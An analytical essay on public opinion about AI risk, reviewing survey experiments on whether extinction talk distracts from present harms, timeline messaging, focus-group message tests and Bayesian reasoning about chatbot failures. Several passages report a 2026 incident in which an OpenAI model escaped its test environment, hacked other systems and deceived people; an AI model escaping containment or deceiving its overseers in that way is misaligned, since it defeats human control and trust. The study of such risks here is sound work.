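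Concern about climate change may be unusually hard to crowd out. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, because opinions settle as a subject becomes familiar. Fear of extinction from AI is newer and, judging by YouGov's polls, less settled, so it may be easier to displace.

On the other hand, worry about one risk may spill over into others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts this *affect-generalisation hypothesis* with the finite pool of worry. Spillover seems more likely between two AI risks than between a virus and the climate, because the AI risks involve the same technology. YouGov's American polls fit spillover better than a fixed supply of worry, since the share of respondents expecting AI to harm society and the share concerned about extinction mostly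 rose and fell together.

### The argument about distraction

In AI, the more common complaint is the reverse, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, one of the four a vice president at Google, made this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 CAIS statement. They argue that human institutions have limited attention and money. Governments pass only so many laws each year, and public debate tends to converge on a few subjects because people copy one another's choice of what to attend to. They conclude that making extinction a global priority would take effort away from problems such as surveillance, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers.

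Richards and colleagues add that a law designed for one danger may be a poor fit for another. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might help stop a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, but they worry that such an emotive subject could backfire.

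*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in the distraction argument. In one version of the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. For this to be a distraction, the talk must have caused the hype, and the hype must have kept people from dealing with present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

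Others fear that present harms make the future danger look unreal. Some critics do contrast the two. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* set "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk against "actual risks", and a *Washington Post* article called the danger "purely hypothetical". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, thinks concern about AI ethics problems such as bias is "poisoning the well" for concern about extinction. In his account, officials in the American administration came to dislike the word "safety" so much that they stopped listening, although many would engage with the argument about extinction once someone explained it. This is one observer's impression of politicians, and it is more about the word's reputation than about whether one worry leaves less room for another.

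The answer matters to campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, raise public concern, and that messages centred on extinction have not mobilised people for long. If concern about present harms crowds out concern about future ones, campaigners who focus on nearer harms would raise concern about AI in general but lower concern about the long-term danger.

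### Three experiments with headlines

The best test of the distraction argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

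Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, all on one assigned topic: catastrophe, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing style the same across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They later decided that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. The third study asked all three questions.

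The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. The *adjusted P-value* is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, values below 0.05 are significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
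| Capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
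| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the last seven changes are positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, just missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Based on the third study's figures, the headlines are unlikely to have lowered any of its ratings of immediate harm by more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Reading about catastrophe therefore does not seem to make people disregard present harms, at least in the short run.

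In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd if a catastrophe means the end of humanity. Perhaps some people rated the impact of a catastrophe lower because they didn't believe it would happen.

Hoes and Gilardi say their results are about "concern", but none of the three ratings measured how worried participants were. The likelihood rating covered only the next ten years, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2045 could sincerely give a low rating.

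### The effect of present harms on concern about catastrophe

If concern about present harms crowds out concern about long-term danger, people who read about bias and misinformation should have rated catastrophic risks lower. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could show whether they did, because this group rated those risks too, but the text of their article gives no effect or P-value for the comparison. A chart shows the average ratings of all four groups in the third study, but the discussion covers only the effects of the catastrophe headlines. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, also covers only those effects.

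People can easily take the result to cover both directions. Mowshowitz claims in the title of his post that worries about AI are usually complements, and he presents the experiments as strong evidence for this. A reader replied that the article's conclusion covers only how talk of extinction affects concern about present harms, and that there is no strong reason to assume the same holds in reverse.

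Worry should pass more readily from catastrophe to everyday harm than the other way around. A story about AI wiping out humanity implies a very powerful AI, which could also spread lies or take people's jobs, but a story about biased hiring software does not imply that AI could ever escape human control. The rise in ratings of immediate harm in the first study is no evidence that headlines about immediate harm would raise ratings of catastrophe.

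Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers could calculate the missing effect, though the estimate would probably be fairly uncertain. The third study's result for catastrophe headlines was +0.31 on the ten-point scale (unadjusted P = 0.04), which suggests a margin of error of about 0.3 points if the groups were of similar size. A clear fall in ratings of catastrophe would support crowding out. A result near zero would rule out a large effect but not a small one.

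### Harms, mistakes and priorities

Even that result would be weak evidence about silly mistakes, because the headlines were about harm, and many AI harms require some competence. A convincing deepfake shows what AI can do, and a story about lost jobs implies that AI can do the work. Neither suggests that AI is too stupid to be dangerous, as a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word might. Testing the effect of such mistakes would require another group, who read about chatbots getting easy things wrong.

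Richards and colleagues think AI is more likely to kill large numbers of people if it is flawed and not very intelligent, for example if someone connects it to nuclear weapons. Readers who share this view could become more worried about a catastrophe after seeing an AI fail, even if they still dismiss the idea of a superintelligence that outwits humanity.

The experiments were also too brief to use up anyone's capacity for worry. Participants read five headlines once, whereas real news about layoffs, scams and deepfakes builds up over months. The British pandemic survey is better evidence on the effects of prolonged worry, but it is about climate change, not AI. Hoes and Gilardi also recruited their participants on Prolific, where people are unlikely to have strong commitments in this debate. Another reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested that people with only a superficial interest may easily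 hold both worries, while those firmly in one camp often dismiss the other.

A danger can also lose its priority without anyone worrying less about it. Suppose a voter's worry about extinction from AI is 6 out of 10 and their worry about losing their job to AI is 5. After a round of layoffs, their worry about their job rises to 8. They are as worried about extinction as before, but it is no longer their main concern about AI, and they would raise jobs with a politician who had time for only one problem. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19* calls such deliberate reordering "rational prioritization". This reordering affects issue importance, which the three ratings do not measure. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes by impact, say how important other social problems were and decide whether to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article does not report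 the results.

Competition for priority may matter most within governments and research funders, whose time and budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the headline experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect of distraction on funding and regulation as an open question. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Mowshowitz, once thought talk of extinction was a distraction but now says he was wrong. He adds that AI safety and AI ethics groups have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they are generally unwilling to work together.

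## Does telling people that powerful AI is near raise their concern?

About a fifth of the doubters in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey were unworried because they thought the danger was far off or today's AI too weak. One response is to tell such people that powerful AI may be only a few years away. Two political scientists have tested this, with job losses as the danger.

### Job-replacing AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060

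In March 2024 Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran a survey experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different date for the arrival of this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group read no timeline.

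Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how confident they were, and rated their worry about job losses. They also said whether they supported policies such as limits on automation, retraining for workers and a universal basic income.

Shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job losses or support for these policies, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a timeline, those readers were more concerned about technological unemployment than people who had read none, but their policy preferences were the same. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 text significantly raised worry by itself. The article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious,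 which conflicts with the abstract.

Group size helps explain why the combined result was clearer. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two of them would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.16 SD. Combining the three timeline groups lowers that threshold to about 0.13 SD, so a small effect of reading any forecast could show up in the combined comparison but not in the separate ones. The experiment does rule out a large effect of the forecast date.

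The texts also hardly changed people's estimates of when job losses would happen. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The texts were supposed to make job losses seem closer, so if readers did not accept the new date, the experiment shows little about how worried they would have been if they had. Keller found the same problem in the climate literature, where many messages failed to change how distant climate change felt.

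### Why a distant date might worry people more

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the experts are right about 2026, and would become 3 points more worried on some scale if convinced. The reader's worry might then rise by 0.3 points. If the same reader gives the 2060 forecast a 60% chance and would become 1 point more worried if convinced, worry would rise by 0.6 points, so the later forecast would have the larger effect.

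In construal level theory, an event feels more distant when it is further in the future or seems less likely. An earlier date for powerful AI reduces the distance in time but may make its arrival seem less likely, so a campaigner who gives one may raise concern in one way and lower it in another.

Other surveys support the idea that early dates conflict with what people already expect. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when three groups expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The groups almost agreed about the end of 2026. By then, the public expected AI to manage three-hour tasks, up from an hour and a half at the time of the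 survey, and the experts expected 3.4 hours. The public therefore expected task length to double by the end of 2026 but then take more than ten years to rise from three hours to eight, which is less than one and a half doublings. This may be an example of people misjudging exponential growth.

Many people also stay calm about their own job when the deadline is near. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked American voters how worried they were that AI would take their job within two years. Forty-seven percent were not worried at all, 24% were a little worried and 27% were fairly or very worried. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found more concern with a different question. In March, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned about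 losing a job within a year for any reason. This is illogical in the same way as YouGov's results on extinction, and suggests that mentioning AI raises the figure. Far more, 79%, were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI.

The credibility explanation remains a guess, because Menon and Zhang did not measure how far people believed the forecasts, which they list as a limit of the study. It also doesn't explain why the 2060 forecast had an effect when few participants had reason to fear for their own job in that year. A 40-year-old who took part in 2024 will be 76 in 2060. Participants may have been thinking of their children, or the text may have reminded them of automation. The result could also be luck, since one of three similar texts can easily reach statistical significance when the others don't. A significant effect for 2060 and no significant effect for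 2026 do not by themselves establish that the two texts differed in their effects.

### What a test about jobs says about long-term danger

The date ought to matter more for job losses than for most dangers. It determines whether the losses come during a person's working life, whereas a catastrophe in 2060 would still kill many people alive now, and their children. If an early date does not make people more worried about work, it seems unlikely to make them much more worried about extinction. The credibility problem should also be worse for extinction, which many people already associate with films.

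A text about automation only has to persuade people that capable AI is coming, because they already know what losing a job means, while a text about extinction must also persuade them that such an AI would be dangerous. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI becomes very capable and a 2% chance of severe harm if it does, which makes the perceived danger 1%. Convincing this person that very capable AI is certain raises the perceived danger only to 2%, but convincing them that the chance of harm is 20% raises it to 10%. Telling people that powerful AI is near is therefore a weak way to raise concern among those who think AI will always do as people tell it, as about four in ten Americans did in the Wisconsin survey.

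The experiment is also nearly three years old. AI was weaker then, fewer Americans expected it to reduce the number of jobs, and the July 2026 incidents had not happened. A forecast that sounded absurd in March 2024 may sound more plausible now.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Some campaigners have instead talked about harms that people can picture in their own lives. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. The researchers wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

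Messages about jobs scored best on average. Messages about children were also highly effective, and the three of them varied least in their scores. Existential risk scored worst, ranking last or second-last among the themes in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them compelling. For the same reason, it can't measure how much any message changes people's minds. Even if all 18 messages made people more worried, some would still rank last. Each person saw each message only about three times, always next to competing messages, and there was no control group. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe did make people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but a message can change what people believe and still be a poor way to get them to sign something.

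Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One mental-health message, in which a user says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, lowered that theme's average, while the other two came out neutral. A different message about extinction might also have done better.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with things they can't connect to their own experience. The evidence for each comes from research on other topics, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested these mechanisms directly for AI.

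Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though no such war had happened. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many older people remembered bombed cities. On this account, people can take an unprecedented catastrophe seriously if a smaller real event helps them picture it. AI had no such event in 2025.

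The four authors work for organisations with an interest in the answer. Trippenbach and Isabella Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, and the other two are at the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They had already recommended appealing to everyday concerns, based on earlier surveys, and they say the message test validates that advice. But they also want governments to prevent catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious motive to make warnings of extinction look weak.

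They plan to mobilise people over near-term harms and use the pressure to win rules that also reduce the larger danger, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. They accept that this may fail and that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. The plan does not require anyone to become more worried about extinction.

Distant dangers fare better when voters are asked about penalties. Toscano and Stone asked voters whether AI companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations. Seventy percent said yes for an AI that convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 69% for an AI that goes rogue and shuts down a power plant, 58% for a major error in a legal case and 43% for incorrect help with studying. Voters were about as willing to punish a hypothetical control failure as a harm to a child that has already been in the news, and more willing to punish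 either than the two capability failures. People can regard rogue AI as serious without finding messages about it the most compelling.

### Political statements in three countries

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which tested whether an argument can shift opinion about AI and work. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Randomly chosen groups read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI. One version promised higher productivity and new jobs, another warned of worse conditions and fewer jobs, and a third combined both and said the future was uncertain. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. A comparison group read no statement.

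In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows the percentage-point change among people who read each statement.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
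| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

These beliefs seem easier to change than the ones Menon and Zhang describe. The statements mostly moved people away from their earlier views. The optimistic statement reduced support for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic statement led mainly optimists to mention job losses.

However, Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in how likely participants thought they were to lose their own job to automation or AI within five years. In an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) similarly found that using generative AI did not make people think their own job was at greater risk. It improved their opinion of the technology, but also made them more supportive of progressive social policies. In both studies, people seemed to respond more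 to how AI might affect society than to how it might affect them personally.

That may explain part of the difference from Menon and Zhang's result. A pessimistic politician gives people a reason to think that society needs to act, whereas a date mainly tells them when powerful AI might arrive. The studies also measured different outcomes. Battiston and colleagues found their clearest effects on a general question about whether politicians should intervene, and smaller effects on most specific policies. Menon and Zhang asked about specific policies and found no effects.

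The effects did not last. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or for any specific policy. The smaller sample could have hidden a small remaining effect, and much had happened in between, including Donald Trump's election.

No statement made people more willing to sign a petition, not even the pessimistic one, which raised demand for government action the most. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did so on the website. Campaigners have trouble turning alarm into action here, as they do with climate change.

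### An hour of argument at Harvard

A longer and more direct case for danger may be more persuasive than a paragraph. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard book talk in March 2026 where attendees' median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

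Both men co-wrote the study. They analysed the answers of 89 people, out of about 180 attendees, who completed the survey both before and after the event.

The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. Participants chose one of seven ranges, and the study coded each by its midpoint, so the median moved by one step, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants gave the same answer both times. The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

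| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who already knew the arguments well did not arrive with higher estimates than newcomers, as they should have if hearing the arguments raises people's estimates. This counts against the natural explanation that newcomers heard something new while the others had already taken the arguments into account. The newcomers who chose to attend a talk with that title may also have been unusually worried already. Participants rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed their view of how much they had known. The fall among experts comes from two people.

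Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though their answers were anonymous. Nobody surveyed them again later, and the Battiston follow-up suggests that some of the effect may have worn off. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for change on that question. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

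Wilson reports a pilot study, run by one person, that points in the same direction. After reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, 52% of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who read something else would provide, because people who have just read a warning can guess which answer is expected.

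The Harvard event and the Menon and Zhang experiment differ in almost every respect, so we can't tell what worked by comparing them. Soares had an hour, a willing audience and the chance to answer objections. He also argued that very capable AI would be dangerous, which a forecast about jobs doesn't cover.

### A real incident in place of a prediction

The most relevant evidence on present failures comes from Engagious, a consultancy that tests messages for paying clients. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women were in separate groups.

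The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the two rounds, the full extent of the break-in at Hugging Face became public, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and deceived people. Engagious reported that this had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Claims about the future that they had treated as conjecture in July now seemed real to them.

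The message that Engagious now recommends starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then tells the Hugging Face story, moves on to future dangers, including AI that threatens people on its own, and ends with proposed regulations. The firm had expected to gain people's trust by discussing familiar harms and then carry that trust over to catastrophic risks, but it found that this was not enough until a real incident connected the two.

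This fits the Trippenbach team's explanation of *The Day After* and the prediction that a control failure has high signal value. Unlike a failure in a poll question, the escape did not have to frighten people on its own, because they learned from the script what it might be a sign of.

The evidence is thin, though. The summary has no scores, and focus groups are too small to estimate how the public would react. Engagious also made other changes to the script between rounds. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users did not think it applied to them, and added one that AI is dehumanising. It also acknowledged in the August script that the risks sound like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes might have helped. Engagious makes money by finding messages that work,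 so it has a commercial reason to report that it found one.

A survey experiment could check the result by randomly assigning people to see the executives' warnings, the Hugging Face story, both or neither. It could also test whether the order of the messages matters.

If most participants in mid-August had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, the news may have reached fewer people by then than its coverage suggested. That would make the executives' September warnings a more likely explanation for a rise in national worry in that month's polls, and the escapes alone a less likely one. This is only a hint, since it comes from a handful of groups and does not measure public awareness.

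### How this compares with climate messages

Menon and Zhang found that telling people job losses were nearer did not raise their support for policies to deal with them, just as Brügger and colleagues' local climate text did not raise support for cutting emissions. They relate their result to this wider literature. One possible reason is that people already favour some policies for other reasons, so extra worry adds little support. In Engagious's July groups, people supported six proposals, including a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

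AI and climate messages are also similar in whose minds they change. In the 63-country study, making climate change feel closer had the most effect on people who were uncertain. At Harvard, newcomers changed most. Among people who used the As-If Machine, those who knew little about science funding changed most. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that the machine made a danger feel closer mainly by reducing the number of people who felt the danger had almost nothing to do with them.

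People probably have less settled opinions about AI than about the climate, which would help explain why a politician's statement or an hour's talk could change their views on AI. But Menon and Zhang's participants were not moved much, so a message doesn't change opinions just because they are unsettled. Unlike the timelines, which gave people a date, the more persuasive messages gave them a reason or an example.

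The main difference is what makes a message believable. A campaigner who warns of floods in the reader's own region can point to past floods there, so bringing the danger closer also makes it seem more certain. In March 2024 nobody could point to an AI that had replaced most legal clerks, and moving the forecast earlier made it less believable. If that is why the early dates failed, describing the Hugging Face break-in before giving a near date should raise worry more than the date alone, and a 2060 forecast should lose its advantage over a 2030 one.

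## When is it reasonable to judge future AI by present failures?

In Engagious's August focus groups, the story of an AI's escape made dangers that participants had considered speculative seem real. In Rethink Priorities' research, one doubter took Siri's poor dictation as a sign that extinction was not close. Whether either inference is sound depends on how likely the failure would have been if the conclusion were wrong, which people rarely estimate.

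### What one silly mistake is worth

*Bayes' rule* gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. You start with how likely you thought something was, then compare how likely the evidence would be if that thing were true with how likely it would be if it were false. The larger the ratio between those two probabilities, the more your estimate should change. Evidence that is equally likely either way should not change your estimate, however striking it is.

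Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that AI reaches dangerous ability within ten years, and then a chatbot makes a silly error. Out of 1,000 possible futures, AI becomes dangerous in 400 and does not in 600. If you would see such an error at this stage in 90% of the dangerous futures and 95% of the others, that leaves 360 dangerous futures and 570 others. The error therefore lowers your estimate only slightly, from 40% to 38.7% (360 out of 930).

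If an AI on its way to dangerous ability would make this error only 20% of the time, you would see the error in 80 dangerous futures and the same 570 others. The estimated chance of danger would then fall to 80 in 650, or 12.3%.

| Chance of the error if AI is heading for dangerous ability | Chance of the error otherwise | Estimate after seeing it (from 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 38.7% |
| 70% | 95% | 32.9% |
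| 50% | 95% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 95% | 12.3% |

All of these figures are invented, but the arithmetic in every row is correct. Someone who accepts the 20% figure is right to lower their estimate to 12.3%. The mistake is the 20% itself, which would be reasonable for a person but not for an AI, because different things are hard for AIs. Chatbots' record supports a figure nearer 90%, since models of the same broad kind were proving famous theorems within a few years of ChatGPT miscounting letters.

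### The sceptic's best case

A serious flaw that persists across generations of models can give a sceptic much stronger evidence than a single blunder. Suppose a flaw survives five generations in a row, and is serious enough that developers on the way to dangerous AI would have a fair chance of fixing it each time. Say each generation has a 70% chance of still showing the flaw if AI is heading for dangerous ability, and a 95% chance if it isn't. The chance that all five generations show it is then 0.70⁵, or 16.8%, in the first case and 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, in the second. This lowers a 40% estimate that AI is heading for dangerous ability to about 12.6%.

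That is almost the same number as the bad 20% assumption produced, but this time the sceptic has good reason for it, because the failure has persisted across generations. A failure in any single generation would be weak evidence.

The multiplication treats each generation as an independent trial, which may give repeated failures too much weight. If all five models share a training method and that method causes the flaw, the last four add little evidence. In the extreme case the five observations count as one, and the estimate falls only to 32.9%. The flaw also has to be one that a dangerous AI could not have. Miscounting letters doesn't qualify, but an inability to carry out a long plan might, as might the poor grasp of the real world that LeCun complained of.

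A sceptic who reasons this way also has to be ready to raise their estimate quickly if the flaw disappears. On the same assumptions, a sixth generation without the flaw would be six times as likely if AI were heading for dangerous ability (30% against 5%), so seeing one would bring the estimate from 12.6% back up to about 46%. Even 12.6% is about one chance in eight, a risk few people would accept of a bridge collapsing or an aircraft crashing.

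### AI as an ordinary technology

The best-known version of the sceptical view doesn't depend on silly mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world as fast as people and institutions can absorb it, which they expect to take decades. This is what they mean by "normal", a word they also apply to electricity and the internet, so it doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

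Part of their case concerns reliability. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says there is a big gap between models and products, and that evaluating a model doesn't tell you whether a product built on it is useful. An AI that can do a task won't necessarily do it every time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor are also among the co-authors of a paper that, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

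The other part concerns adoption. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, and they expect regulation and the consequences of errors to slow adoption further wherever a mistake could hurt someone.

On this view, present failures are good evidence about the near future, since a tool that invents court cases today will not be able to run a law firm next year. Their implications for danger are less clear. By the same calculation, an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right finishes the 100-step job 90% of the time, so unreliability can go away quickly. Reliability also matters less to an attacker, who needs a break-in to work only once, than to a customer, who needs the AI to work every time. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would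 have about a 92% chance of getting in at least once in 50 attempts, provided nobody noticed the failures and stopped it.

Slow adoption doesn't protect against every danger either. It limits how fast hospitals and banks take up AI, but the models that escaped in July 2026 were in a developer's own tests and had no customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that ability is not the same as power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish's summary of a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and the forecaster Eli Lifland, describes this distinction as central to the disagreement. Lifland's side thinks very capable models will more or less inevitably become powerful. Kapoor's side thinks institutions decide how much power an AI system gets and can keep deciding it. If Kapoor's side is right, people who want to know how dangerous AI will be should look at its permissions and safeguards more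 than at its mistakes.

### Forecasts that failed

Sceptics can also point to a long record of wrong predictions. As dkalish notes, computing pioneers in the 1950s and 60s predicted machines that could do "anything a man can do" within a decade or two. When the predictions failed, the field entered its first "AI winter", a period of lost confidence and funding.

Someone who thinks experts habitually promise powerful AI too soon should include that record in their starting estimate. They might reasonably start at 20% instead of 40%, and a silly error would then lower the estimate to 19.1%. They shouldn't count the record again each time a chatbot makes a mistake.

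More recent forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but found that progress was only somewhat faster than before. For 2026, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by 15–30%, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, then investigated Anthropic and found that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was contributing to the research. The pioneers' failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that forecasts always err in the same direction.

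### The level and the rate of improvement

The main reply to the sceptic is that a mistake shows where AI is now, while the danger depends on where it is going. METR has the most widely used measure of how fast AI is improving, the *time horizon*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long each one takes them. It then gives an AI the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve:

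log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length for a person)

Here α stands for the AI's ability and β for how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If α is 4, β is 1 and lengths are in minutes, the horizon is 2⁴, or 16 minutes, and the AI will succeed on about 27% of 32-minute tasks. The horizon measures how hard a task the AI can do, not how long it can work unsupervised. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

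In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means about tenfold growth in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

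| If the horizon doubles every | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 27 hours | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| 7 months | 27 hours | about 90 hours | about 290 hours |
| Never (progress stops) | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |

The top right figure is well over a year of full-time work for one person. All three rows start from the same AI making the same mistakes today, so nobody can tell the rows apart by looking at those mistakes.

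### Why fast growth is hard to picture

People tend to underestimate exponential growth even when they have the numbers in front of them. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later without calculating. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Wagenaar and Sagaria report that it was not unusual for two thirds of people to give an estimate below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growth processes improved people's estimates.

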